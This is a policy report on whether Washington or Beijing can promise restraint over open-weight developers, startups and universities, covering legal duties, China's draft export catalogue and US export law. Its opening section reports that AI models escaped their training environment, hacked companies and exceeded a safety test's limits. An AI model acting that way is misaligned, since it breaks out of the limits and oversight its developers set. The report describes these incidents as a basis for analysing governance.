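# Can the United States or China promise AI restraint for open-weight developers, universities and startups?

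## What does it mean for a government to promise restraint for developers it does not own?

A restraint commitment is a government's promise that developers in its jurisdiction will not do a stated thing, such as train an AI model above a certain size or publish one with certain abilities. Promises from the United States and China would matter most, because nearly all the leading developers work in one of the two countries. Neither government owns more than a few of them. Most are private companies, many of which give their models away, but university groups, state institutes, small startups and hobbyists also develop models. If either government promised the other restraint, it would be making a promise about what all these developers will do.

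The question became a diplomatic one in the second half of 2026. In July a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three other organisations the same month. Dylan Welch lists these incidents in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* and adds that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of a safety test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace their most advanced work so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, but President Trump rejected calls to slow down.

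### Weights, open release and training compute

A trained AI model is a list of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training starts with random values. A computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with new batches over trillions of words. Anyone with a copy of the final weights and enough hardware can run the model.

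Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with their strongest models, which lets them refuse a request, cut off a customer or add a safeguard after a new danger appears. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and gives up those controls. Hall points out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that users can also remove the safeguards the developer built in. People often loosely call these models "open source", though the developers seldom publish the training data or code.

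Many developers use Chinese open-weight models. Hall cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models there were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so this figure overstates open models' share of all AI use, but it is a fair sign of what developers pick when they have a choice.

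Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a training run. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with decimals. For the common design in which every weight takes part in processing every piece of text, engineers use a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For each token, each weight requires about two operations to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate the correction. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 17 days.

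Because of that arithmetic, many proposals for limiting AI start from compute. A regulator can estimate a training run's compute before it begins, from the number of chips and the length of the run, and can write a compute threshold into law, which is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Large runs also need a compute holder, meaning a company or state body that owns or rents out enough AI chips for a run of that size, and there are far fewer compute holders than programmers. But compute is an imperfect measure of a model's ability, because developers can get the same ability from less compute by using better methods or distillation, in which they train one model on the outputs of another.

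A frontier developer is one whose best model is at or near the highest capability anywhere. A trailing developer reaches the same capability some months later, and this delay is called the lag. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the frontier by some months, so a promise that covered only frontier developers could leave out most open-weight developers.

### Three acts: train, release, use

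A promise can restrain three different acts, and control over one of them does not bring control over the others.

Training takes weeks or months in a data centre, on chips that draw a great deal of power. A government that knows where those chips are has some chance of stopping it.

Anyone who has a model's weights can release them in an afternoon, and once other people have copied them, no later order can recall the copies. A ban on training above a threshold does not affect weights that are already public. A ban on release still leaves the developer with a finished model that it can run in-house or sell access to, and that could be stolen.

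Use covers everything that happens after that, including modification. Someone who trains a released model further produces a derivative model, which may have abilities or behaviours the original developer never intended. Use can take place in any country. Hall reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack, American closed models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. It did not need approval from any Chinese official or company, and an attacker with the same file would not have needed it either.

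Some of the danger in using a model comes from outside its weights. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, attributes much of it to the "harness", the software around a model that lets it run code and open files on its own. A government could keep a promise about weights while people in its territory built increasingly capable harnesses for models that had already been released.

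Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley quoted by Hall, objects to the whole approach. He doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable abilities once capable models are freely available. His objection is hard to answer for models already published but weaker for future ones, because it assumes that developers elsewhere will keep publishing, which a reciprocal promise would try to change. For future models, the objection therefore depends on whether the other government can get its developers to comply.

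Proposals often move between the three acts without saying so. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the United Nations Security Council in September to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then move on to systems for governments to verify each other's commitments. The first step, a restraint on use, is the easiest of the three acts for a government to agree to because nobody defends what it forbids, but it is the hardest to enforce for open-weight models.

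### The developers at issue

Five kinds of developer raise the problem in different ways.

- Chinese companies that publish their models, such as DeepSeek, in Hangzhou.
- American companies that do the same. Nvidia, better known for its chips, publishes the weights of its Nemotron models.
- University groups and state institutes. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which has government backing, publishes a family of models under the name Intern.
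- Startups, such as Arcee AI, a small American company that trains and publishes the Trinity models.
- People and firms that modify released models. In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Chinese censorship had kept it from answering, and published the result as R1 1776.

The kinds overlap. Moonshot, for example, is both a startup and a leading Chinese open-weight firm. Developers of the last kind, who modify existing models, are often under a different government from the company that trained the model. If R1 1776 had been dangerous, a promise by Beijing about Chinese developers would have covered its original training, and a promise by Washington would have covered its later modification.

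### How a state promises for private parties

Under international law, a state is not ordinarily responsible for what private people do. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, an act counts as the state's own if it is done by one of its organs, or by people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. A company that trains a model for its own profit fits neither category. To be responsible for that company, a government has to take on a separate duty, which can take two forms.

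Under an obligation of result, a state guarantees an outcome. If it promises that no developer in its jurisdiction will release a model above some level of capability, and one does, the state has broken its promise, however hard it tried to prevent the release. Under an obligation of conduct, the state promises to make an effort by passing laws, monitoring developers and enforcing the rules. Lawyers call the required standard of effort due diligence. If a developer releases a model despite the state's serious effort to prevent it, the state has not breached its obligation.

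International courts tend to read duties about private behaviour as duties to make an effort, even when the wording seems to promise a result. The nearest precedent is deep-seabed mining. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, states that sponsor private contractors to explore the seabed have a responsibility "to ensure" that the contractors follow the rules. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the judges who hear such cases, advised that "to ensure" does not mean achieving compliance every time. A sponsoring state has to "deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". The judges added that the standard is higher for riskier activities, and that measures which are diligent today may stop being so as science and technology advance. AI safeguards could become inadequate in this way within a year.

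The International Court of Justice took a similar position in 2007, when it ruled in Bosnia's case against Serbia that the extent of a state's duty to prevent genocide depends partly on its capacity to influence the people concerned. If the same reasoning applied to AI, two governments could sign the same commitment, and the one with more control over its companies would have to do more to meet it.

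A government will hesitate to sign an obligation of result covering thousands of people it cannot watch. An obligation of conduct is easier to sign, but the other side then has to judge that government's effort by examining its laws, budgets and prosecutions. A government can also use an obligation of conduct as an excuse. If a Chinese or American firm publishes a model that its government had promised to hold back, the rival has to work out whether the firm evaded its government's controls or officials chose not to stop it.

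Arms-control treaties deal with this through national implementation, in which each state undertakes to turn the treaty into law that binds its own people. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, requires every party to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development or possession of such weapons on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The duty to prohibit is an obligation of result, which a government can meet by passing a statute. The duty to prevent is much closer to an obligation of conduct, which is judged by a state's efforts rather than by whether they succeed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cultured anthrax bacteria in the early 1990s, a decade after Japan had joined the convention. On this reading, Japan's compliance depends on what its law and police had done to stop the cult.

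Governments can be slow to pass the laws that apply a treaty to private actors. The United States ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but did not make private possession of biological weapons a crime until 1990. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's main sponsors, violated it by running a secret weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The convention had no inspectors who could have discovered this.

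The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is stricter. Article VII requires each party to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, to enforce the ban with criminal penalties, and to apply those penalties to its nationals abroad. Each party must also set up a national authority to deal with the treaty organisation and the other parties. Other articles open private industry to inspection, depending on the quantity of chemicals a plant produces. For example, phosgene was used as a poison gas in the First World War but is also used to make ordinary plastics, so the treaty lets companies produce it. A state must declare any plant that produces more than thirty tonnes a year, and international inspectors may visit those that produce more than two hundred.

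This is the better model for AI because it governs a lawful industry whose products have good and bad uses, and it leaves small producers largely alone. The one part that doesn't carry over is controlling supply through production. A tonne of phosgene is in one place and a factory can use it only once, so whoever controls production controls most of the supply. Weights can be copied at almost no cost, so controlling the production of an open-weight model limits its supply only until the model is released.

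### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

Nothing that the two governments had agreed by early December 2026 comes near either treaty.

The earliest text is the only one that deals directly with open models. On 23 July ministers from the economies of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum to which both countries belong, met in Chengdu, chaired by Li Lecheng, China's industry minister. In the statement published by APEC (2026), they urged governments to back open-source models and projects whose makers apply "strong security assurance" while developing and deploying them. They did not define that phrase or name anyone to judge whether makers meet it. The statement mentions startups as businesses that need better access to finance, and academia as a partner for sharing good practice. A second statement, which APEC (2026) issued after a forum in Chengdu the next day, repeats the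 sentence on open source word for word.

According to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026), Li called the statement APEC's first on AI to secure ministerial cooperation on open source. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, saw the phrase about security as a way for hesitant governments to test and verify open models before deploying them. That is a reasonable hope, but the ministers encouraged governments to support these developers and did not ask any developer to withhold anything.

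In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry described as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents relevant to national security. Within days, President Xi made a state visit to Washington, which produced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' versions of the outcome. They match almost clause for clause, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where China's State Council writes "AI".

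Neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. These gaps matter a good deal for open-weight developers. If a startup publishes a model and someone abroad uses it to attack a hospital, the incident could belong to the startup's country, the attacker's country, or neither. Such a channel is also only for reporting things that have already happened, so it doesn't restrain anyone from training, releasing or using a model.

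Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On the morning of the talks, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

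Trump's tone had shifted a little by November. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). At the same talks, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. In its only sentence on AI, Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

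Bessent added a third item the next day. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This item is also missing from the Chinese account. It is the most definite commitment of the year, and it concerns the two governments' own armed forces, so neither government has to take responsibility for a private developer to keep it.

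The statements on AI that the two governments issued after the September and November meetings do not mention open-weight companies, universities, startups or people who modify models. Each government has domestic measures that apply to some of these groups, including the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by American companies, and China's draft export catalogue, but neither measure is a promise to the other country. Beijing also has a diplomatic reason to keep quiet about open release. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, and presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

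## Can Beijing stop DeepSeek, Alibaba and Chinese startups from training or releasing a model?

Beijing can almost certainly stop a well-known Chinese company from releasing a model, although there is no public case of it doing so. Training would be harder to stop, because China's AI rules don't limit the size of the models a company may train. To prevent a training run, officials would have to pressure the company directly or cut off its supply of chips.

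Beijing has five main ways of controlling AI developers: a filing requirement for services offered to the public, limits on staff travel and foreign deals, state funding and computing power, informal summonses, and export controls.

### Filing a public service

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. The requirement applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. The company tests its own model and submits the results. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many of them political, and for acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample.

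The regulator has used "filing" as an approval process. The search company Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but for months admitted only people from a waiting list. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, after the regulator had cleared a first group of companies.

The filing requirement restrains only the use of models inside China. As the measures are worded, a company that posts weights for download without running a public service has little to file, and research that isn't offered to the public is exempt. The requirement affects small developers mostly through the models they build on. Under the 2024 standard, anyone building a service on another company's model was to choose one that had already been filed. An app that merely calls such a model needs a simpler registration with local officials. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 services,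 and local offices had registered another 105 apps.

Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for registering AI projects on campus, requires staff and students who adapt an existing model to give its filing number or state that it has none. Staff and students also have to register projects that are still in development, including the training of new base models. This gives the university an inventory of its own projects, but registration is not a state licence to train.

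### Staff and foreign deals

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon after that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. By July 2026 the Straits Times was reporting that Beijing had expanded travel curbs to top AI staff at private firms.

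The best-documented case of a blocked deal is Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, and within two weeks several Chinese ministries had opened an investigation. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again.

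Beijing followed this with general regulations on overseas investment, which took effect on 1 July. Officials also investigated whether other AI startups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

None of this stopped Manus from training, releasing or operating anything, but it makes leaving China harder for a developer that wants to avoid a restraint commitment. Such a developer could otherwise move to Singapore and continue with the same staff and methods, outside Beijing's jurisdiction. Beijing has shown that it will pursue a company that tries this, at least when an American buyer is involved.

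### State money and computing

Local governments own stakes in several AI startups. In March 2025, Hangzhou's city investment funds led a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) in Zhipu (now Z.ai). A state shareholder can object internally to a model's release, and a startup that expects to need more public money has a reason to take the objection seriously.

This influence weakens as developers raise private money. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) mentions a reported $15 billion investment in DeepSeek by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. A developer with that much private money does not depend on a city fund. Officials could still restrict private investment, and in the summer they discussed new limits on who may fund Chinese AI startups.

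Computing power gives the state a more direct hold on training. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips to run the finished model, and the release slipped. The officials delayed a leading model by months even though they were only trying to build up a domestic chip industry. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia also suggests that developers may work around official guidance when it gets in their way.

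### Summonses and the July talks

Chinese regulators often summon company executives for a talk before they issue a formal order, and sometimes instead of issuing one. The executives know that harsher action can follow. In November 2020, four financial regulators summoned Jack Ma and two other leaders of the payments company Ant Group, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended what would have been the largest share sale in history.

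In the weeks before 8 July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with major technology firms about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended, as did officials from the planning agency. The Straits Times attributes this to three people familiar with the discussions. Two of them said the proposed limits covered open models as well as closed ones. One said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.

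The scope of the restrictions was unsettled, and they might have applied only to future models. Neither the agencies nor the companies commented. Later that month, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the ministry was also consulting companies about training data and chip designs.

Part of the motive was fear of Anthropic's Mythos, an American model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two of the Reuters sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. At a round table in May, Chinese legal experts had also proposed restricting open-source AI by tier. Developers of basic tools would make a simple filing, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models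 would stay off the public internet or inside China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the round table.

That top tier would have been the kind of ban on release that a restraint commitment on open-weight models would need. The draft Beijing published three months later was much milder.

### Announcement No. 48

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It first became important for AI in August 2020, when the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Chinese ministries added technology for personalised content recommendations to the catalogue, so ByteDance could not include TikTok's algorithm in a sale without Beijing's permission.

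On 16 October 2026 the same two ministries, commerce and science and technology, proposed a much larger addition, which the Ministry of Commerce (2026) published as Announcement No. 48. The draft covers 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest medicine and solar power. It would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26.

China's technology trade regulations ban the export of some technologies and restrict the export of others. A company that wants to export a restricted technology applies to the ministry, which has 30 working days to decide. If the ministry approves, the company receives a letter of intent, and only then may it begin serious negotiations with the foreign party. After signing the contract, the company must submit a second application, for the export licence.

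The annex to the announcement contains the thresholds. As Rong reports them, the draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- training the model took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights);
- the model ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

A model can meet the draft's size test without meeting its compute test. Many large models now use only a small part of their weights for each token (word fragment), and only those weights count as N in the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a thirtieth of the draft's compute limit. A model with 2 trillion weights that used 50 billion at a time and trained on 30 trillion tokens would meet the size test,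 but it would need only about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, an eleventh of the compute limit.

So for Chinese developers, who are short of chips and have learned to use fewer, model size will often matter first. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was then the world's largest open model, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). Rong also puts Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Rong ranks it among the world's ten largest, and that ranking would be enough.

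Unlike a fixed number, the ranking test keeps up with the technology, because a model stops qualifying as better ones appear. But rankings vary from one benchmark to another, and a developer can't know a model's rank until the model exists.

Some of the draft's rules depend on a model's data or purpose instead of its size. The draft bans the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under China's data security law, and restricts those trained on "important data", the next class down. It also restricts capable agent software (the "harness" around a model), such as systems that can break a task into 20 or more steps and complete 90% of them. Rong expects this rule to affect agent frameworks from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai if the companies transfer them abroad.

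### What the draft does to open release

The exceptions matter more than the thresholds for open-weight developers, because the controls do not apply to technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The published weights of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are therefore exempt, but ERNIE 5.0 is not, because Baidu has kept it closed.

For future releases, by contrast, a spokesman said in a Ministry of Commerce (2026) question-and-answer statement issued the same day that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences and could in effect export as soon as they reported. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also distinguishes between models that are already open and models that companies open later.

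Before October, a company could post its weights abroad without telling the Ministry of Commerce. Under the draft, posting the weights of a model above any of the thresholds becomes a technology export that requires a licence, which the ministry has decided for now to grant automatically. The ministry could later stop a release without a new law by removing open-source release from the list of cases that qualify for automatic licensing, so that the ordinary procedure would apply.

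It might not even need to do that, because the draft bans the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. The obvious targets are specialised hacking tools, but a strong general model can write malicious code too. An official who wanted to block a particular model could try to argue that the ban covers it, and automatic licensing could hardly apply to a banned export. Whether the ministry would read the ban so broadly is unknown.

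The draft is stricter about giving a model to one foreign customer than about giving it to everyone. Alibaba would need an ordinary licence to install an unpublished model above the thresholds on a foreign bank's own servers, but the licence would be automatic if it published the same weights. A rule meant to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would do the opposite. The arrangement makes more sense as protection for Chinese intellectual property, since an open release gives no foreign company an exclusive advantage. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan defends the revision as a way to keep China's best technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. The official account in Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) does mention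 the risk of losing control over technologies. The ban on malicious-code tools fits that concern, but the treatment of open weights does not.

The controls do not cover use over the internet. A foreign customer who uses a restricted Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface (API) receives only its answers, and the ministry does not count that as exporting the model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more oversight of transfers.

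### Registration, DeepSeek and MiniMax

The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export on the ministry's website. This applies when the exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. It also covers exports that had begun by 16 October but were not complete. Exporters must give their own name and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price.

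Those questions suit a sale, but an open-weight release has no single recipient or destination, and usually no price. Exporters also decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so the ministry depends on developers to report their own compute and judge their own rank.

The first results came six days later, when Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading AI startup, had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", as quoted by Stan. Neither company immediately answered requests for comment. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the clearance did not open a new market for the company.

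Nothing in the announcement indicates that the ministry approves or refuses registrations, yet the account described the two companies as having obtained rights by completing one. The wording may just be loose, but it may also mean that registration works as a form of permission. Chinese regulators turned chatbot filing into an approval process in 2023, and they could do the same with the registration of releases.

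The ministries took comments until 15 November and had apparently not published a final catalogue by early December. Until they do, the thresholds determine only who has to register, and the automatic licences are still only a stated intention.

### Why the releases have continued

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing has chosen not to stop open releases. He is certain that the government could keep Chinese companies from publishing weights "whether through legal or other means", and he infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in the release of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3.

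Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control, and has not yet decided how much of one to give up for the other. Much of his case rests on a speech that Xi Jinping gave at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which some listeners took as a Chinese commitment to open weights. Webster thinks they overlooked the rest of the speech. That line belongs to the first of Xi's four views, and the second calls for greater awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. The speech ends with a call for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source also goes back to a national AI plan of 2017, before large language models existed.

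Webster finds it more plausible that the Communist Party would turn against open models over a cyber threat to Chinese interests than over their use by dissidents, the reason many people expect. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese citizens still has to go through platforms that check identities and monitor posts. So far the models may not have been good enough at hacking to worry officials. Webster cites an analysis by the American and British governments that rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent top Chinese models as significantly behind. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US–China technology policy quoted by Shen (2026) in *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, similarly says that as open models approach the abilities of Mythos, China may decide they are too dangerous to release.

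Other observers attribute the continued releases to the benefits China would lose under a ban. Webster himself lists many of these benefits. Free models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut expensive American competitors. They help startups attract investors and staff. Publishing weights also eases the chip shortage, because users can run the models on their own hardware. The Chinese law article *从代码开源到权重开放* similarly describes open weights as a strategy for offsetting the American blockade on computing power and adapting models to Chinese chips faster.

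Withdrawing Chinese models would also be diplomatically awkward. Those models first made Chinese AI attractive to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and the ministry's spokesman promised these countries extra help with the technology exports they need for joint projects.

The two explanations are compatible, and the October draft supports both. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is letting open models out for now while making clear that it can stop them. But the two explanations lead to different expectations about a promise. If officials are holding back because they haven't yet seen a model that frightens them, a dangerous enough model would lead them to restrict releases without any American concession. If they are holding back because China gains from openness, they will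 want something in return for restrictions, and an American promise to withhold open weights would offer China little. American companies could keep selling access to closed models, and they would gain many of the customers that Chinese open models lost.

Webster's argument is weak because nobody has seen Beijing use this power. He reasons from the Chinese state's strong record of intervening in companies in other fields. In both the Manus order and the Ant suspension, officials undid a very large transaction on short notice. Stopping a release is easier in that the company only has to do nothing, but harder to time, because the order must arrive before the upload, whereas Beijing had months to unwind the Manus deal.

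By the reasoning in the Bosnian genocide case, Beijing's power over these companies also means that a Chinese promise would require more of it. If a company as prominent as Alibaba published a forbidden model, Washington would probably not believe that officials had tried and failed to stop it.

### Does anything restrain training?

The draft catalogue would require an export licence to send a finished model abroad if its training compute passes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it would not restrict the training itself. A Chinese company could train a model with ten times that much compute, keep the weights in China, and sell access worldwide without applying for a licence. If it also offered the model to the Chinese public, it would have to file the service with regulators, by which time the training would be over.

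The ministries could fairly easily turn parts of the draft into a rule on training, since they could apply its tests for size and compute before a run begins. Detecting unreported runs would be harder. Owners register a technology for export only when they want to send it abroad, so the ministry would not learn through registration about a model that a company keeps in China.

Officials may not need a written rule to stop the largest training runs. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a company that wanted to finish in a month would need around a hundred thousand. Few Chinese companies have that many, and officials know who they are. Officials could stop such runs for a time by summoning each company, backed by the state's influence over chips and data centres. This is an inference from the kinds of pressure Beijing has used for other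 purposes, since there is no public record of Chinese officials telling a company to halt a training run because the model might be dangerous.

A limit far below 10^26 FLOP would be harder to enforce. The same ten thousand chips would finish a training run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount DeepSeek needed for V3, in under ten days, and many more developers could rent enough hardware for a run that size. Summoning a few executives would no longer be enough, so Beijing would need inspectors or reports from cloud companies.

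### Do small startups feel it?

Chinese startups vary widely, and Beijing can pressure those that have listed or plan to list in Hong Kong about as easily as it can pressure Alibaba. Z.ai and MiniMax have been listed there since January 2026, and Rong reports that Moonshot plans to follow in early 2027. A mainland company that wants to list in Hong Kong has to file with China's securities regulator, which can stop a listing on national security grounds. Moonshot therefore has a strong reason not to defy an official request before it lists.

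Most small startups are below the thresholds. A team that adapts a model of 30 billion weights is far below 2 trillion, and it could hardly afford 10^26 FLOP. The team could still come under the draft if it trained on "important data", which has no minimum size, or if its model was unusually efficient and reached the world's top ten. Otherwise it can publish abroad without registering anything.

Small startups also have less say in the rules. The ministry says it listened to the views of "major enterprises" before it wrote the draft, and the companies that sources said attended the July talks were large or well known. Those firms have lawyers and government-relations staff, so they learn early what officials want, while a small startup may not find out until it is in the news.

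The Manus case shows that Beijing will intervene against a startup, even one that has left the country. But officials acted after Meta had announced a purchase worth more than $2 billion. A small team uploading a file to a foreign website is less conspicuous, and the registration system relies on the team to recognise that its model is on the list. If the team ignored the rule, officials could punish it afterwards, which might deter others. They could also tell Chinese hosting sites to remove the model, but neither step would recover the copies already downloaded abroad.

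## Can Washington restrain American developers that release weights?

An American company could probably publish a model's weights today without breaking any federal law. No federal statute requires permission for such a release, and export regulations exempt technology that anyone can obtain. A new licensing law would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Washington has much more power over models that companies run on their own servers. In June 2026 it used export law to force two of the strongest such models offline for nearly three weeks.

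### What American developers publish

Most large American developers publish smaller or older models and keep their best ones closed. Meta has introduced Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough for a personal device, but sells access to Muse Spark 1.1 without releasing the weights. MacCarthy reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that in August 2026 Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but keeps the models behind ChatGPT closed. Google publishes its Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed. xAI has published versions of its Grok model after replacing them with better ones.

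Nvidia publishes more than the others, including much of the data on which it trained its Nemotron models. It can afford to because it sells the chips people need to run them. Startups such as Reflection AI, Thinking Machines and Arcee AI have no second business to support them. Reflection has said it will publish weights but keep most of its training data and methods private.

For now, the largest American companies would give up little by promising not to publish frontier weights, so the promise would be a poor bargaining chip. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that if Washington proposed joint rules for open-weight models when no American ones were strong enough to be covered, the proposal could look like a pretext for "kneecapping" China's AI industry. If both countries had such models, each would be giving up something comparable.

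### Export law stops at publication

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology. Cremean (2026) explains that these controls can cover information as well as products, and transfers to foreign people as well as to foreign countries.

The department's regulations exclude technology and software that the owner has made available to the public without limits on further distribution. Posting a file on an open website is enough. The department can therefore require a licence before a company sends privately held weights to a laboratory in Shanghai, but no export rule applies if the laboratory downloads weights that the company has posted for everyone.

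The exclusion is a regulation, so the department could narrow it without Congress. It did so in 2020, when it kept control over files that a 3D printer or automated machine tool can use directly to make a gun, even when someone has posted them online. Weights are similar in that a machine uses them directly and hardly anyone reads them. An administration could write a comparable exception for weights above some level of ability, and would then have to defend it in court.

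When the department did write export controls for weights, it exempted open ones. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Beijing put the same figure in its draft catalogue 21 months later. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule's broad exclusion of published weights, which left most open-source development uncontrolled.

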